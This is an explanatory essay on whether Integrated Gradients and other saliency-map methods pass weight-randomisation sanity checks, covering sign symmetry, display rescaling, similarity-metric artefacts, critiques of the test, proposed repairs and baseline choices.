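Reversing the signs of all the output weights $w_k$ reverses the sign of every attribution and leaves the absolute map unchanged. Random weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero are as likely to be $w$ as $-w$. So for every randomised network whose signed map has a rank correlation of 0.3 with the trained map, there is an equally likely one with −0.3. The expected correlation is therefore exactly zero, whatever the lower layers contain.

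The same reasoning applies to the plain gradient and to Gradient times Input, which fits the observation that the signed curves of all three methods coincide on Inception v3. The reasoning holds only if the explained output is a logit, not a probability, and the weights are drawn symmetrically around zero. Sundararajan and Taly's experiment meets both conditions.

So a signed correlation of zero shows that the signs depend on the output weights, which can't be said of guided backpropagation. But a method that assigned signs at random would get the same result, so it doesn't show that the trained network's signs are informative.

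An average of zero over images could come from individual maps that each closely resemble either the trained map or its negative. The result for the non-black pixels makes this unlikely. A map and its negative have identical absolute values, so the absolute correlation would have stayed near 1, but it dropped to 0.4.

### What the display removes

Converting the attributions to a picture loses the same two pieces of information, their sign and size. In the following four-pixel example, the display divides each map by its largest absolute value, so every map uses the full range of brightness.

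| Pixel | Trained network | Randomised network | Absolute map, either network | Signed map, trained | Signed map, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.02 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 10 | 0.01 | | | |

The trained network's attributions are at least 200 times as large as the randomised network's, and three of the four pixels have attributions of opposite sign. Yet the two absolute maps are identical. The signed maps differ, but they do not show that the total has dropped from 10 to 0.01, because rescaling removes the difference in magnitude.

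Sundararajan and Taly use two colours to show the signs. They still rescale every map, which they acknowledge destroys the information about size, so they print the sum of the attributions under each one. This helps less than it seems to, because the sum is just the difference between the network's scores for the image and the baseline, which anyone can compute without an attribution method. Readers can tell from it that the network no longer recognises the digit, but not which pixels matter.

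Rescaling can also hide most of the attribution. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) measured how attributions spread over the pixels of 63 images, and found that a few pixels have very large attributions while a long tail of pixels has small ones. In IG's map of the fireboat photograph, a viewer can see roughly the 500 strongest pixels, which hold only 7.7% of the total size of the attributions. Covering 80% would take around 150,000 of the million pixels in an image.

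A display of the fireboat map has to include pixels about 25 times weaker than the strongest one to cover three quarters of the positive total. Those weak pixels get a brightness of about 10 out of 255 and look black. Clipping the top 1% of values reduces the ratio from 25 to 5, which makes the weak pixels visible but makes the strongest ones indistinguishable from one another.

This fix makes it harder for the maps of randomised networks to look different. The more a display compresses the range of attributions, the less it shows their size and the more it shows only where they are not zero. On MNIST with a black baseline, those places are the digit, whatever the network's weights.

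### How IG's creators drew their own maps

The absolute map predates the work of Adebayo and colleagues. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an early account of IG, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) summed the absolute values of each pixel's scores in the three colour channels, then scaled the pixel's brightness in the original photograph in proportion to this sum. They warned that such pictures show only how importance is distributed within one map, not how large it is.

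The 2017 post on Unofficial Google Data Science did the same and described the attributions as a soft window over the image. Each picture in the post also has its own brightness scale. According to the post, some of the pictures, which show gradients at several brightness levels of the photograph, would look nearly black on a common scale.

The second multiplication by the image, through the window, strengthens the copy. For a grey pixel with value $v$ and a black baseline, the size of the attribution is $v\,|\bar g|$, and the window turns it into $v^2\,|\bar g|$. In a randomised network, a pixel of value 0.8 is then on average 16 times as bright as a pixel of value 0.2, compared with four times in the plain absolute map. The logarithm of $v^2$ has a variance of $4V$, so the approximate floor becomes

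$$\frac{4V}{4V + 1.23}.$$

For the value of $V$ that matches the digits, the floor rises from 0.42 to about 0.75. If the gradients of the three colour channels are independent, summing their absolute values cancels some of the noise and raises the floor further.

Adebayo and colleagues displayed the maps without such a window, so it can't explain their results. But it made the pictures through which many people first saw IG even less likely to show a difference between a trained network and a random one. One proposed repair, adding the channels with their signs, avoids the loss of sign but not the second multiplication.

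Sundararajan and colleagues used both kinds of display in their main paper on IG. The photographs of objects have the brightness scaling, while the retinal images show positive attributions in green and negative ones in red on a grey copy of the image. The grey copy also adds the original image to the display, but at least in different colours from the attributions.

By 2019 the advice had changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call it dangerous to ignore the sign, because the attributions of two very different networks can then look similar. They recommend showing both signs at first and hiding the negative attributions only if they are redundant. They were redundant in the fireboat map, where negative pixels always appeared next to positive ones. The researchers explained this as edge detection, with positive values on one side of an edge and negative values on the other.

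### The reply

Adebayo and colleagues responded to the note in their later, longer paper. They concede its main numerical point, that the signed correlation falls to zero, but use it to argue against visual inspection, which does not separate networks "of similar structure but widely differing parameters". Their argument is that people judge a saliency map by looking at it, and the structure of the input is still visible after the signs have flipped.

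This reply has some force, because Sundararajan and Taly agree that for images people use the pictures, not the numbers. The observation about edges also supports it. If positive and negative attributions lie on either side of an outline, randomising the weights may swap the two colours, but a viewer still sees a coloured outline in the same place. Only someone who reads the signs closely, as Sundararajan and colleagues did for the diabetic eye network, would notice the swap.

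Adebayo and colleagues also computed SSIM and the HOG measure on signed maps, and both stayed high for IG. This supported their view, because both should have fallen if absolute values were the whole problem. But one reason not to rely on these measures is that HOG, in its usual form, treats a change from dark to light like a change from light to dark, so a map and its negative get the same histogram.

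SSIM has a version of the shared-zeros problem. In a patch where both maps are close to zero, the means, variances and covariance are negligible next to the formula's constants, so the patch scores about $k_1/k_1 \times k_2/k_2 = 1$. Attributions are long-tailed, so most patches of a rescaled map are close to zero, and SSIM can be high because the maps share empty areas. This follows from the formula, but nobody in the exchange measured how much it contributes to IG's SSIM.

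Binder and colleagues later agreed with the note. They summarise it as showing that IG passes the cascading test when the signs are kept, and they add that the 2018 tests used unsigned attributions. That is true of the workshop paper, but the longer paper reports both signed and unsigned results, so the dispute is about which should count.

### From digits to photographs

Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the workshop paper does not seem to show that attribution methods are untrustworthy, and they say they do not show the methods to be trustworthy. They tested one method on one dataset and expected the same effects for other methods and tasks.

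The argument only partly applies to photographs. The signed correlation also falls to zero on Inception v3. But if only 1% of a photograph's pixels are exactly black, the formula for shared zeros gives a correlation of 0.03, which is too low to explain the high absolute correlation of IG's maps there. The floor from the multiplier can explain more of it, by an amount that depends on the photograph's contrast.

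Neither effect explains why the rank correlation of the plain gradient also levelled off in the workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. The plain gradient has no multiplier and no baseline, so something in the network must have partly preserved the order of the pixels.

The note also leaves open whether a better display would help people, and calls for more work on how viewers interpret the difference between random and actual attributions. In a 2019 study by Sundararajan and colleagues, five ophthalmologists compared pairs of maps of the same retinal image that differed only in how the attributions were drawn. Over 87 images, they preferred the plain map to one with a compressed range by about two to one, mostly because the compressed map highlighted irrelevant features. Over another 51 images, they preferred outlines around the important regions to the compressed map by a similar margin.

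The study recorded the doctors' preferences, and all the maps came from a trained network. It therefore can't show whether signs and a common scale would have let the doctors tell that network's maps from a randomised network's.

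## The view that the test itself misleads

Binder and colleagues dispute an assumption shared by the copying view and the defence of IG, that low similarity after randomisation is a good result. They argue that a noisy method gets low similarity just because it is noisy, and that a correct map should often stay similar, because randomising a network from the top leaves much of its computation in place. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, add that the usual test images show a single object, which the maps for a trained network and a random one may both be right to highlight.

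### Two tests that disagree

Binder and colleagues ran the cascading randomisation on three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, and averaged the results over the first 1,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set. The maps of the plain gradient, Gradient times Input and IG changed most, which counts as the best result. Guided backpropagation did worse, and so did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

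They then ran a faithfulness test on the same photographs. For each map they found the 30 square regions with the highest average attribution, replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, and recorded how far the network's probability for the class fell. A blurred patch keeps the colours but loses the texture, so the altered photograph still resembles a natural one. With regions 15 pixels wide, the patches cover at most 13% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat IG and the other two gradient methods on all three networks.

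The contradiction doesn't show which of the two tests is at fault. Binder and colleagues admit that blurring patches makes an image partly implausible, and that altering the regions differently would give different numbers. Blurring also changes detailed regions more than smooth ones, so a map that just marked the textured parts of a photograph might do well on the blurring test without using the network. Guided backpropagation comes close to producing such a map, since in theory it approximately restores the image whichever class is being explained.

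At least four of the six critics, Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek, also have a stake in the outcome, because they co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. This is no reason to doubt their theorems, which anyone can check, but it could have influenced their decision to use a faithfulness test as the standard.

### Why noise gets the best score

In the SSIM formula, the second fraction contains the covariance of the two patches. If the patches have nothing to do with each other, the covariance is zero and the fraction shrinks to

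$$\frac{k_2}{k_2 + v_A + v_B},$$

which is close to zero when the patches vary by much more than the small constant $k_2$. Binder and colleagues prove that, among all maps with given patch means and a covariance of zero or more, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is exactly zero. The assumption of a non-negative covariance matters little. Without it, the absolute value of SSIM reaches its minimum at a covariance of $-k_2/2$, which is almost zero anyway.

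Independent random numbers have a covariance of zero, so a program that ignored both the photograph and the network and output new random noise each time would get the best possible score. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect measured this when they compared IG's maps with random noise and found values below 0.005.

Real methods are only partly noisy, but the noise still lowers their scores. Suppose each map is the sum of a meaningful part with variance $s$ and a noisy part with variance $n$, and that the noise in one map is unrelated to the noise in the other. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two meaningful parts. If the means are equal and the constants are negligible,

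$$\mathrm{SSIM} \approx \frac{r\,s}{s+n}.$$

A method with $r = 0.8$ scores 0.8 without noise and 0.4 if half of the variance is noise. A noise-free method with $r = 0.4$ also scores 0.4, although its meaningful part is much more sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues think SSIM is unsuitable for ranking methods because it gives these two cases the same score. They prove similar results for the rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps.

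This argument is limited because two correct maps, such as the gradient maps of two linear functions with unrelated weights, can also have a covariance of zero. Low similarity is therefore not evidence against a method, even though noise can produce it.

### Whether IG's maps are noisy

Binder and colleagues rely on *The Shattered Gradients Problem* for the claim that gradient methods are noisy, and they say the noise affects IG less than Gradient times Input because IG averages many gradients. But according to that paper, which analyses networks at initialisation, the effect should weaken during training. The effect is also much weaker in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and combine it with the output. The predicted correlation between gradients at different inputs is practically zero in a plain network of 100 layers, but between 0.1 and 0.7 in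 a residual network of the same depth, depending on how strongly the network scales down the layers that the connections bypass. All three networks in the comparison have skip connections of some kind.

Binder and colleagues rescaled each attribution map so that its average squared value was 1, then computed the mean squared difference between the maps from before and after randomisation. Two uncorrelated maps with means near zero give a value of 2. The plain gradient and IG came close to 2, which Binder and colleagues call conspicuous and interpret as a possible sign of noise.

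A simpler explanation is the symmetry of the random output weights. It brings IG's signed rank correlation to zero, and it also makes the average product of the trained and randomised maps zero. For signed maps of a logit, the mean squared difference then averages 2 however smooth the maps are, so a value of 2 could come from either noise or the random output weights.

The rescaling may also explain why the two studies report such different SSIM values for IG. Adebayo and colleagues found that IG's SSIM stayed high, while Binder and colleagues found it among the lowest. The first group divided each map by its largest absolute value, and the second by its root mean square. Suppose that the largest attribution is 50 times the root mean square, that $k_2$ has its usual value of 0.0036 for maps between −1 and 1, and that the means are zero. Two unrelated maps then have an SSIM of

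$$\frac{0.0036}{0.0036 + 2 \times 0.02^2} \approx 0.82$$

if we divide by the maximum, and about 0.002 if we divide by the root mean square and leave the constant unchanged. If the software adjusted the constant to the new range, the difference would disappear. Binder and colleagues have a separate objection to the maximum, which is that it depends on a single pixel and varies a lot from map to map.

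Other measures can err in the opposite direction and make unrelated maps look alike. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer that produces its own explanation map. After full randomisation, that map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but its 10% most important patches overlapped with the original ones by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The cosine of two unrelated maps with no negative values is

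$$\frac{1}{1 + (\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean})^2},$$

so it is 0.96 whenever the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean. A smooth map gets a high cosine simply because it is smooth.

IG changed more than any other method in that study, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. Two unrelated maps of absolute Gaussian noise would have a cosine similarity of about $2/\pi$, or 0.637. If the study computed the similarity on absolute attributions, IG's result is about what noise would give, so it supports the critics' warning as much as it supports IG.

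### What randomising from the top leaves in place

The critics' second argument concerns the middle of the cascade, where the network computes $g(\phi(x))$, with trained lower layers $\phi$ and random upper layers $g$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the whole network can't either, whatever $g$ is. A correct map must then give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation.

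This applies to IG as well. By the chain rule, the slope for pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial g}{\partial \phi_k}\,\frac{\partial \phi_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the second factor is zero for every unit $k$ everywhere on the path from the baseline to the image, the averaged gradient is zero and so is the attribution. In real networks, the lower layers respond at least weakly to most pixels, so we can only say that weakly used pixels will tend to keep small scores.

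Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the network up to layer 12 and randomising the rest five times. They used LRP to explain three images, labelled "tench" (a fish), "golf ball" and "church". The outline of the fish, a person's fingers and hat, the ball and the flagstick kept their importance after randomisation, while the surface of a lake, the skin and the grass stayed unimportant. A map that explained only the activations at layer 12, without any classifier on top, also gave the lake and the grass little importance.

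This may be why the rank correlation of the plain gradient levelled off in the workshop version of the 2018 test, which neither the multiplier nor the display could explain. The lower layers still had their trained weights and may have kept part of the pixel ranking. The argument weakens as more layers are randomised, and no longer applies once no trained weights are left. Any picture that IG still shows then must come from the input multiplier or the architecture.

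Skip connections preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34 and compared the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after. The scores remained clearly correlated, so the network was still giving similar answers. They describe the output as approximately the sum of a part $A$, which depends on the randomised layer, and a part $B$, which bypasses it. For any method whose attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of their separate attributions, as is the case with IG, the map also splits into two parts:

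$$\mathrm{IG}(A + B) = \mathrm{IG}(A) + \mathrm{IG}(B).$$

Randomising the layer changes only the first term. If the second term accounts for 80% of the variance in the map, and the new first term is unrelated to the old one but equally large, the two maps have a correlation of 0.8. This would be the correct result, and a method could only get a lower correlation by leaving out $B$ or adding noise.

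The argument applies to the layer-by-layer form of the test, where everything above the randomised layer still works. In the cascading form, the output layer is randomised first, which destroys the predictions at once. Adebayo and colleagues found that IG's maps for Inception v3 kept the structure of the photograph after they randomised any single layer. The argument can't explain that result, because Inception v3 has no skip connections.

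### How large activations survive random weights

The third part of this argument is a theorem about the first randomised layer. Each unit in that layer adds up the activations below it, multiplied by random weights with a mean of zero. If a unit has twenty inputs, ten with an activation of 3 and ten with an activation of 1, and the weights have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the total contribution of the large activations has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{10 \times 9} \approx 9.5\sigma$, and that of the small ones $\sigma\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2\sigma$.

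The ratio of two independent normal variables with a mean of zero follows a Cauchy distribution. If the large activations contribute a positive total, the probability that the small ones match or exceed it is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(3) \approx 0.10 .$$

More generally, suppose the activations in the large group are at least $K$ times those in the small group, and the small group has $c$ times as many members. The probability is then at most $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1\pi \arctan(K/\sqrt{c})$.

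| Ratio of activations | Size of the small group relative to the large one | Highest probability that the small group wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 0.25 |
| 3 | equal | 0.10 |
| 10 | equal | 0.03 |
| 3 | nine times as many | 0.25 |

The last row matters in practice because small activations usually outnumber large ones. Binder and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities from the activations of their three networks over the 1,000 photographs. They compared the top 5 to 15% of activations in each layer with the bottom 10 to 50%, and found the probabilities were small.

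The researchers link activations to attribution maps by showing that LRP and Gradient times Input give the larger score to the input that contributes more to a unit, if neither input connects to anything else. IG with a zero baseline also has this property, because both inputs have the same averaged slope at the unit and only the weight times the input differs. So regions that strongly activate the last trained layer are likely to keep large scores after randomisation. The signs of those scores can still change, and the researchers say the test is most misleading when it uses absolute scores.

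The theorem covers a single unit, and for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on examples from LRP and guided backpropagation. A supporter of the test could also accept the theorem but object that a map which mostly reflects the lower layers does little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

*Playing the network backward* offers some evidence that a stable map can hide a large change in the computation. The paper describes the backward pass as a set of random routes from the output to the pixels, in two versions, one of which reproduces the plain gradient and the other a form of LRP. It compares the routes in the trained and randomised networks using a distance that is 0 if every route has the same probability in both networks and 1 if they share no routes. The distance rose sharply with the first randomised layer and stayed near its value for fully random networks,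 while some of the maps kept their structure. Across images, the correlation between this distance and the similarity of the maps was never stronger than 0.19. The paper concludes that the maps do fail the test, and that the information about the weights is lost when the routes are added up into a picture. It does not compute these distances for IG.

Other researchers still use the test but give it less weight. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. Its version randomises the last three layers of VGG-16, which leaves all 13 convolutional layers trained. By the critics' argument, even a correct method should produce somewhat similar maps before and after this randomisation.

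### Images with a single object

Yona and Greenfeld question the images used in the test. In MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the picture, and many ImageNet photographs show one centred object. A random network can still form a useful representation of its input, so its map might reasonably highlight the digit, as the trained network's map should. The two maps would then be alike even if the method depended entirely on the network.

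They express this as a problem of confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on, so a comparison on one task mixes the effect of the network with the effect of the task. Their remedy is to add up the differences between maps over several tasks. For an image $x$, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

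where $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability that the image came from task $t$. The original test is the special case in which the only tasks are natural ones such as recognising digits.

They then built tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else than a random one:

- **Half-deleted digits.** They deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with a probability of one half and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete.
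- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name the one from the first of two groups of classes. It reached an accuracy of about 77%.

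On the half-deleted digits, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, although it had failed the original test. On the pairs, the fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of a network without fine-tuning highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient gave equally accurate maps. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, done properly, gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient over guided backpropagation.

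They present example maps but no similarity scores, and they tested only these two methods, so we can't tell from the results how IG would do. In the pairs task, IG could pass if its averaged gradient were small over the irrelevant photograph. The half-deleted digits would be a harder test for IG, because the evidence that a digit is incomplete lies in the empty lower half, which is always blank in an IG map with a black baseline.

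The revised test is also easier to pass, because a visible difference on any one task is usually enough to make the sum non-zero. An edge detector would still fail it, but Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that such a weak condition may not distinguish between existing methods.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström and co-workers tried to keep the test but remove its faults. The workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) proposed two new versions, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) evaluated them in more detail. Weber and Lapuschkin, two of the four researchers on the later paper, had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues.

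The smoothed test addresses noise in the maps by adding random noise to the input 50 times, averaging the resulting maps for each network, and only then comparing the trained network's average with the randomised network's. On ImageNet, this considerably raised the SSIM of gradient methods such as SmoothGrad, but barely changed that of guided backpropagation and one version of LRP. The largest gap between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

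Averaging over 50 noisy copies narrowed the gap, as the noise argument predicts, but only by about a tenth on VGG-16 and less on ResNet-18. Either most of the gap has another cause, or 50 copies don't remove most of the noise. Using 300 copies made little further difference. The researchers warn that noise may be a genuine property of a method, so removing it before the test could give methods that are noisy in use better scores than they deserve.

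They also compared randomising from the top layer down with randomising from the bottom layer up. In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet dropped to chance, about 0.1%, after one layer was randomised. But the maps changed faster from the bottom up, and the differences between methods became smaller. Guided backpropagation and LRP, which had seemed almost insensitive to the weights, now appeared more sensitive. This supports the claim that trained lower layers keep the maps from changing much, although the ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

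The second new version, the entropy test, doesn't compare two maps at all. It sorts a map's attributions into 100 bins by value and computes the entropy of the histogram, which is zero if all the attributions fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly. The score is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map $e$ to that of the fully randomised network $\hat e$:

$$q = \frac{H(\hat e) - H(e)}{H(e)} .$$

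For example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. The idea is that a random network produces less certain predictions, so its explanation should carry less information. This test needs only two maps per image and does not depend on the order of the layers.

However, a histogram doesn't record where the attributions are. Shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change its entropy, so the entropy test can't determine whether a photograph is still visible in the map. IG on MNIST has a further problem, because the zero attributions of the black pixels, about 80% of the map, fall into the same bin in every network. Even if the remaining 20% spread evenly over the other 99 bins, the entropy would be only 1.42, against a maximum of 4.61 for 100 equally full bins.

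Hedström and colleagues applied the entropy test to ten methods, including IG with a zero baseline and 20 steps, and to random attributions as a control. No method was best across all the datasets and networks. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 result. The random control ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings it still ranked above SmoothGrad and one version of LRP.

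They also measured how reliable each test is. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and the same ranking after a slight disturbance of the inputs or weights, and different ones after a severe disturbance. The reliability score combines these requirements, and a perfect score is 1. They calculated it for groups of methods, one of which consists of IG and GradientSHAP, a variant of IG that uses random baselines.

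| Dataset and network | Original test | Smoothed test | Entropy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.550 | 0.608 | 0.690 |
| Clothing images, LeNet | 0.594 | 0.613 | 0.625 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.576 | 0.608 | 0.577 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.523 | 0.533 | 0.548 |

Both new tests score higher than the original in every row, but on ImageNet the differences are no larger than the standard deviation between runs, about 0.03 to 0.06. For the group that includes IG, only the entropy test on MNIST gives a clear gain. These scores evaluate the tests and don't show whether IG's maps are good.

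### The yes-or-no reading

The critics accept the principle behind the test. Binder and colleagues agree that changing a network's weights should change its predictions and therefore its explanations. In their view, the similarity score can serve as a "binary test" of whether randomisation affects the map, but it can't rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld also agree that nobody should debug a network with a method that is independent of it.

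The 2023 conference version of the critique is milder than the 2022 version, which argued specifically against ranking methods by top-down randomisation. The 2023 version warns against using any one test as the sole criterion. Both versions also say that a mostly random network has no obvious connection to how a well-trained one is used. Adebayo and colleagues used mostly random networks because they wanted maps that help people find faults in a network.

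IG passes the test on this reading. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps of all the methods they tested changed to some degree. They concluded that all of these methods pass the binary test, including guided backpropagation, which failed most clearly in 2018.

A yes-or-no test still needs a threshold. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) proposes one for the layer-by-layer form, taken from earlier work on how SSIM relates to perceived similarity. A method counts as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings the SSIM below 0.99. This threshold is easy to meet. Pure noise would pass, and so would a map whose SSIM dropped only to 0.95. The visual objection to IG was that people still recognise the bird after randomisation, and a map can pass at this threshold while the bird is still clearly visible.

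## Repairs that change the multiplier, the baseline or the path

The most direct way to keep the photograph out of the map is to drop the multiplier, which contains it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this by running the cascading randomisation on both global IG (the full product) and local IG (the averaged gradient alone). Most other modifications of IG keep a multiplier and change the baseline or the path, usually to get cleaner maps of trained networks, and their inventors rarely ran the randomisation test. Where a paper reports no result, we can predict one from the noise-times-input model. In this model, a random network's averaged gradient is noise, and the expected size of an attribution is proportional to the pixel's distance from the baseline.

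### Images without the multiplier

Kokhlikyan and colleagues used an Inception network and Xavier initialisation, which sets the spread of each layer's random weights according to the layer's size. They repeated the randomisation ten times per layer. From the third randomised layer on, the local maps looked random, while the global maps still showed the image. The SSIM of the local maps was almost half that of the global maps, and the pattern was similar when averaged over ten images.

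This is what the copying view predicts. In a ReLU network without biases, and with a black baseline, local IG is the plain gradient, which Adebayo and colleagues found to be sensitive to the weights. The edges that convolution produces without training could account for some of the remaining half of the SSIM, and so could the empty areas that SSIM counts as similar. Binder and colleagues showed that a noisy method gets a low similarity just for being noisy, so a random-looking map isn't necessarily a good one.

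The signed rank correlation could not separate the two versions, because it fell to about zero for both as soon as the last layer was randomised. This follows from the symmetry of the random output weights.

They also measured infidelity, which is the squared error in using the attributions to predict how the output changes under a given perturbation of the input. For global IG the perturbation was the whole difference between image and baseline, so the infidelity is the squared error in completeness. It averaged 2.8 for the trained network and 12.7 million midway through the cascade, an error of about 3,600 in the score, so the program may not have computed the maps accurately. The researchers think that the random weights made the network less smooth, which made the numerical integral inaccurate. They recommend more integration steps, or replacing ReLU and max-pooling with smooth versions,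 which reduced the infidelity considerably. Even an accurate integral would leave a copy of the photograph in the map, because the multiplier brings it in whichever gradients the program averages.

They also repeated the shuffled-labels test on MNIST. The global maps still showed the digit, whereas the local maps carried almost no structure from the input. Finally, they ran the cascade on the local forms of eight methods, including DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at a baseline. The maps changed for every method that does not modify gradients during backpropagation. Guided backpropagation has no multiplier to drop, and its maps did not change much.

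### Text

The same experiment gave a different result on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of several hundred numbers, and IG gives each number an attribution. Readers can't interpret single entries of the vector, so the researchers added up each token's attributions, keeping their signs, to get one score per token.

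Both local and global IG then changed as soon as the first layer was randomised. For both versions, the median cosine similarity and median rank correlation between the scores before and after randomisation were close to zero, although the rank correlation varied more than it had for images. The researchers attribute this to positive and negative values cancelling in the summation, and to embedding vectors having no visible pattern to copy.

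The noise model supports their explanation. If the averaged gradients are noise with standard deviation $s$, a token's score is a sum of many random terms, and its standard deviation is $s$ times the length of the vector from the baseline to the token. The multiplier therefore matters only through the token's overall distance from the baseline. If these distances vary by about 10% from token to token, the variance of their logarithms is about 0.01, and the expected absolute rank correlation of two unrelated maps is

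$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 1.23} \approx 0.01 .$$

For pixels, whose distances from black run from zero to the maximum, the same formula gave about 0.45.

However, the similarity scores alone would not have shown this, because they keep the signs and so average zero for a logit with or without a copy. Comparing absolute scores as well would have made the experiment more informative.

### The price of dropping the multiplier

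Local IG answers a different question from IG, as a linear function of two features shows:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2, \qquad x = (1, 6), \qquad x' = (0, 0).$$

The output is 9. IG attributes 3 to the first feature and 6 to the second, which add up to 9. Local IG gives 3 and 1, and their sum of 4 has no meaning here. IG measures how much each feature contributed to the output, while local IG measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. Here the two methods rank the features in opposite order.

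Local IG also depends on the units of measurement. If we measure the second feature in units ten times as large, its value becomes 0.6 and its weight becomes 10. The function's output is the same, and IG still gives 3 and 6, but local IG now gives 3 and 10.

This loss is unavoidable. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, cite a theorem by Eric Friedman about path methods, the family of methods that add up gradients along some path from a baseline to the input, as IG does. According to the theorem, they are the only methods that always have completeness together with the following three properties:

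- **Dummy:** a feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the attributions of a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Affine scale invariance:** changing a feature's units or zero point changes nothing.

For a linear function with weights $w_i$, every path method gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, because the slope is constant and only the feature's total change matters. A method with all four properties must therefore multiply by the difference from the baseline, at least for linear functions, and any method that avoids copying the input must give up one of the properties.

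Dropping the multiplier has smaller drawbacks for images than for other data, because all pixels share the same units and their sensitivities are at least comparable. Local IG can also give nonzero scores to black pixels, which would be a clear advantage in the task with half-deleted digits. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare the maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of the structure comes from the input, rather than replace one version with the other.

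### What each baseline does to the copy

Keeping the multiplier preserves completeness, and a different baseline may make the multiplier look less like the photograph. Under the noise model, the copy of the photograph in a random network's map is a picture of $|x_i - x'_i|$. The table below gives this distance for five pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

| Baseline | Pixel 0 | Pixel 0.2 | Pixel 0.5 | Pixel 0.8 | Pixel 1 |
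|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average of black and white, same gradients | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| One image of uniform noise (expected) | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| Average over many noise images, same gradients | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With a white baseline, white pixels disappear instead of black ones, and the copy is a negative of the photograph.

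**Black and white.** Some researchers compute IG once with a black baseline and once with a white one, and average the attributions. For a linear model with weight $w$ and a pixel of value $v$, the average is

$$\tfrac12\big[w v + w(v - 1)\big] = w\left(v - \tfrac12\right),$$

which is IG with a mid-grey baseline. The darkest and brightest pixels now stand out equally, and mid-grey pixels disappear. In a digit image the black background and the white stroke get the same expected brightness, so only the grey pixels at the edges of the stroke appear as a dark outline.

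In a nonlinear network the two paths pass through different images and can have different averaged gradients. If these have the same standard deviation $s$ and correlation $c$, the standard deviation of the averaged attribution is

$$\frac{s}{2}\sqrt{v^2 + (1-v)^2 - 2c\,v(1-v)} .$$

With $c = 1$, this is the mid-grey result. With $c = 0$, it varies only between $0.35s$ and $0.5s$, so the copy becomes much fainter. The repair should therefore work better in deep plain networks than in networks with skip connections, whose gradients at different inputs are more alike, though this is a prediction. Both paths also end at the same image, which raises $c$.

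**Noise.** With a single baseline of uniform noise, the expected distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|v - x'| = \frac{v^2 + (1-v)^2}{2},$$

which is 0.5 for black and white pixels and 0.25 for mid-grey ones. Pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 get the same expected brightness, where a black baseline makes one four times as bright as the other. A viewer should therefore find the photograph much harder to recognise.

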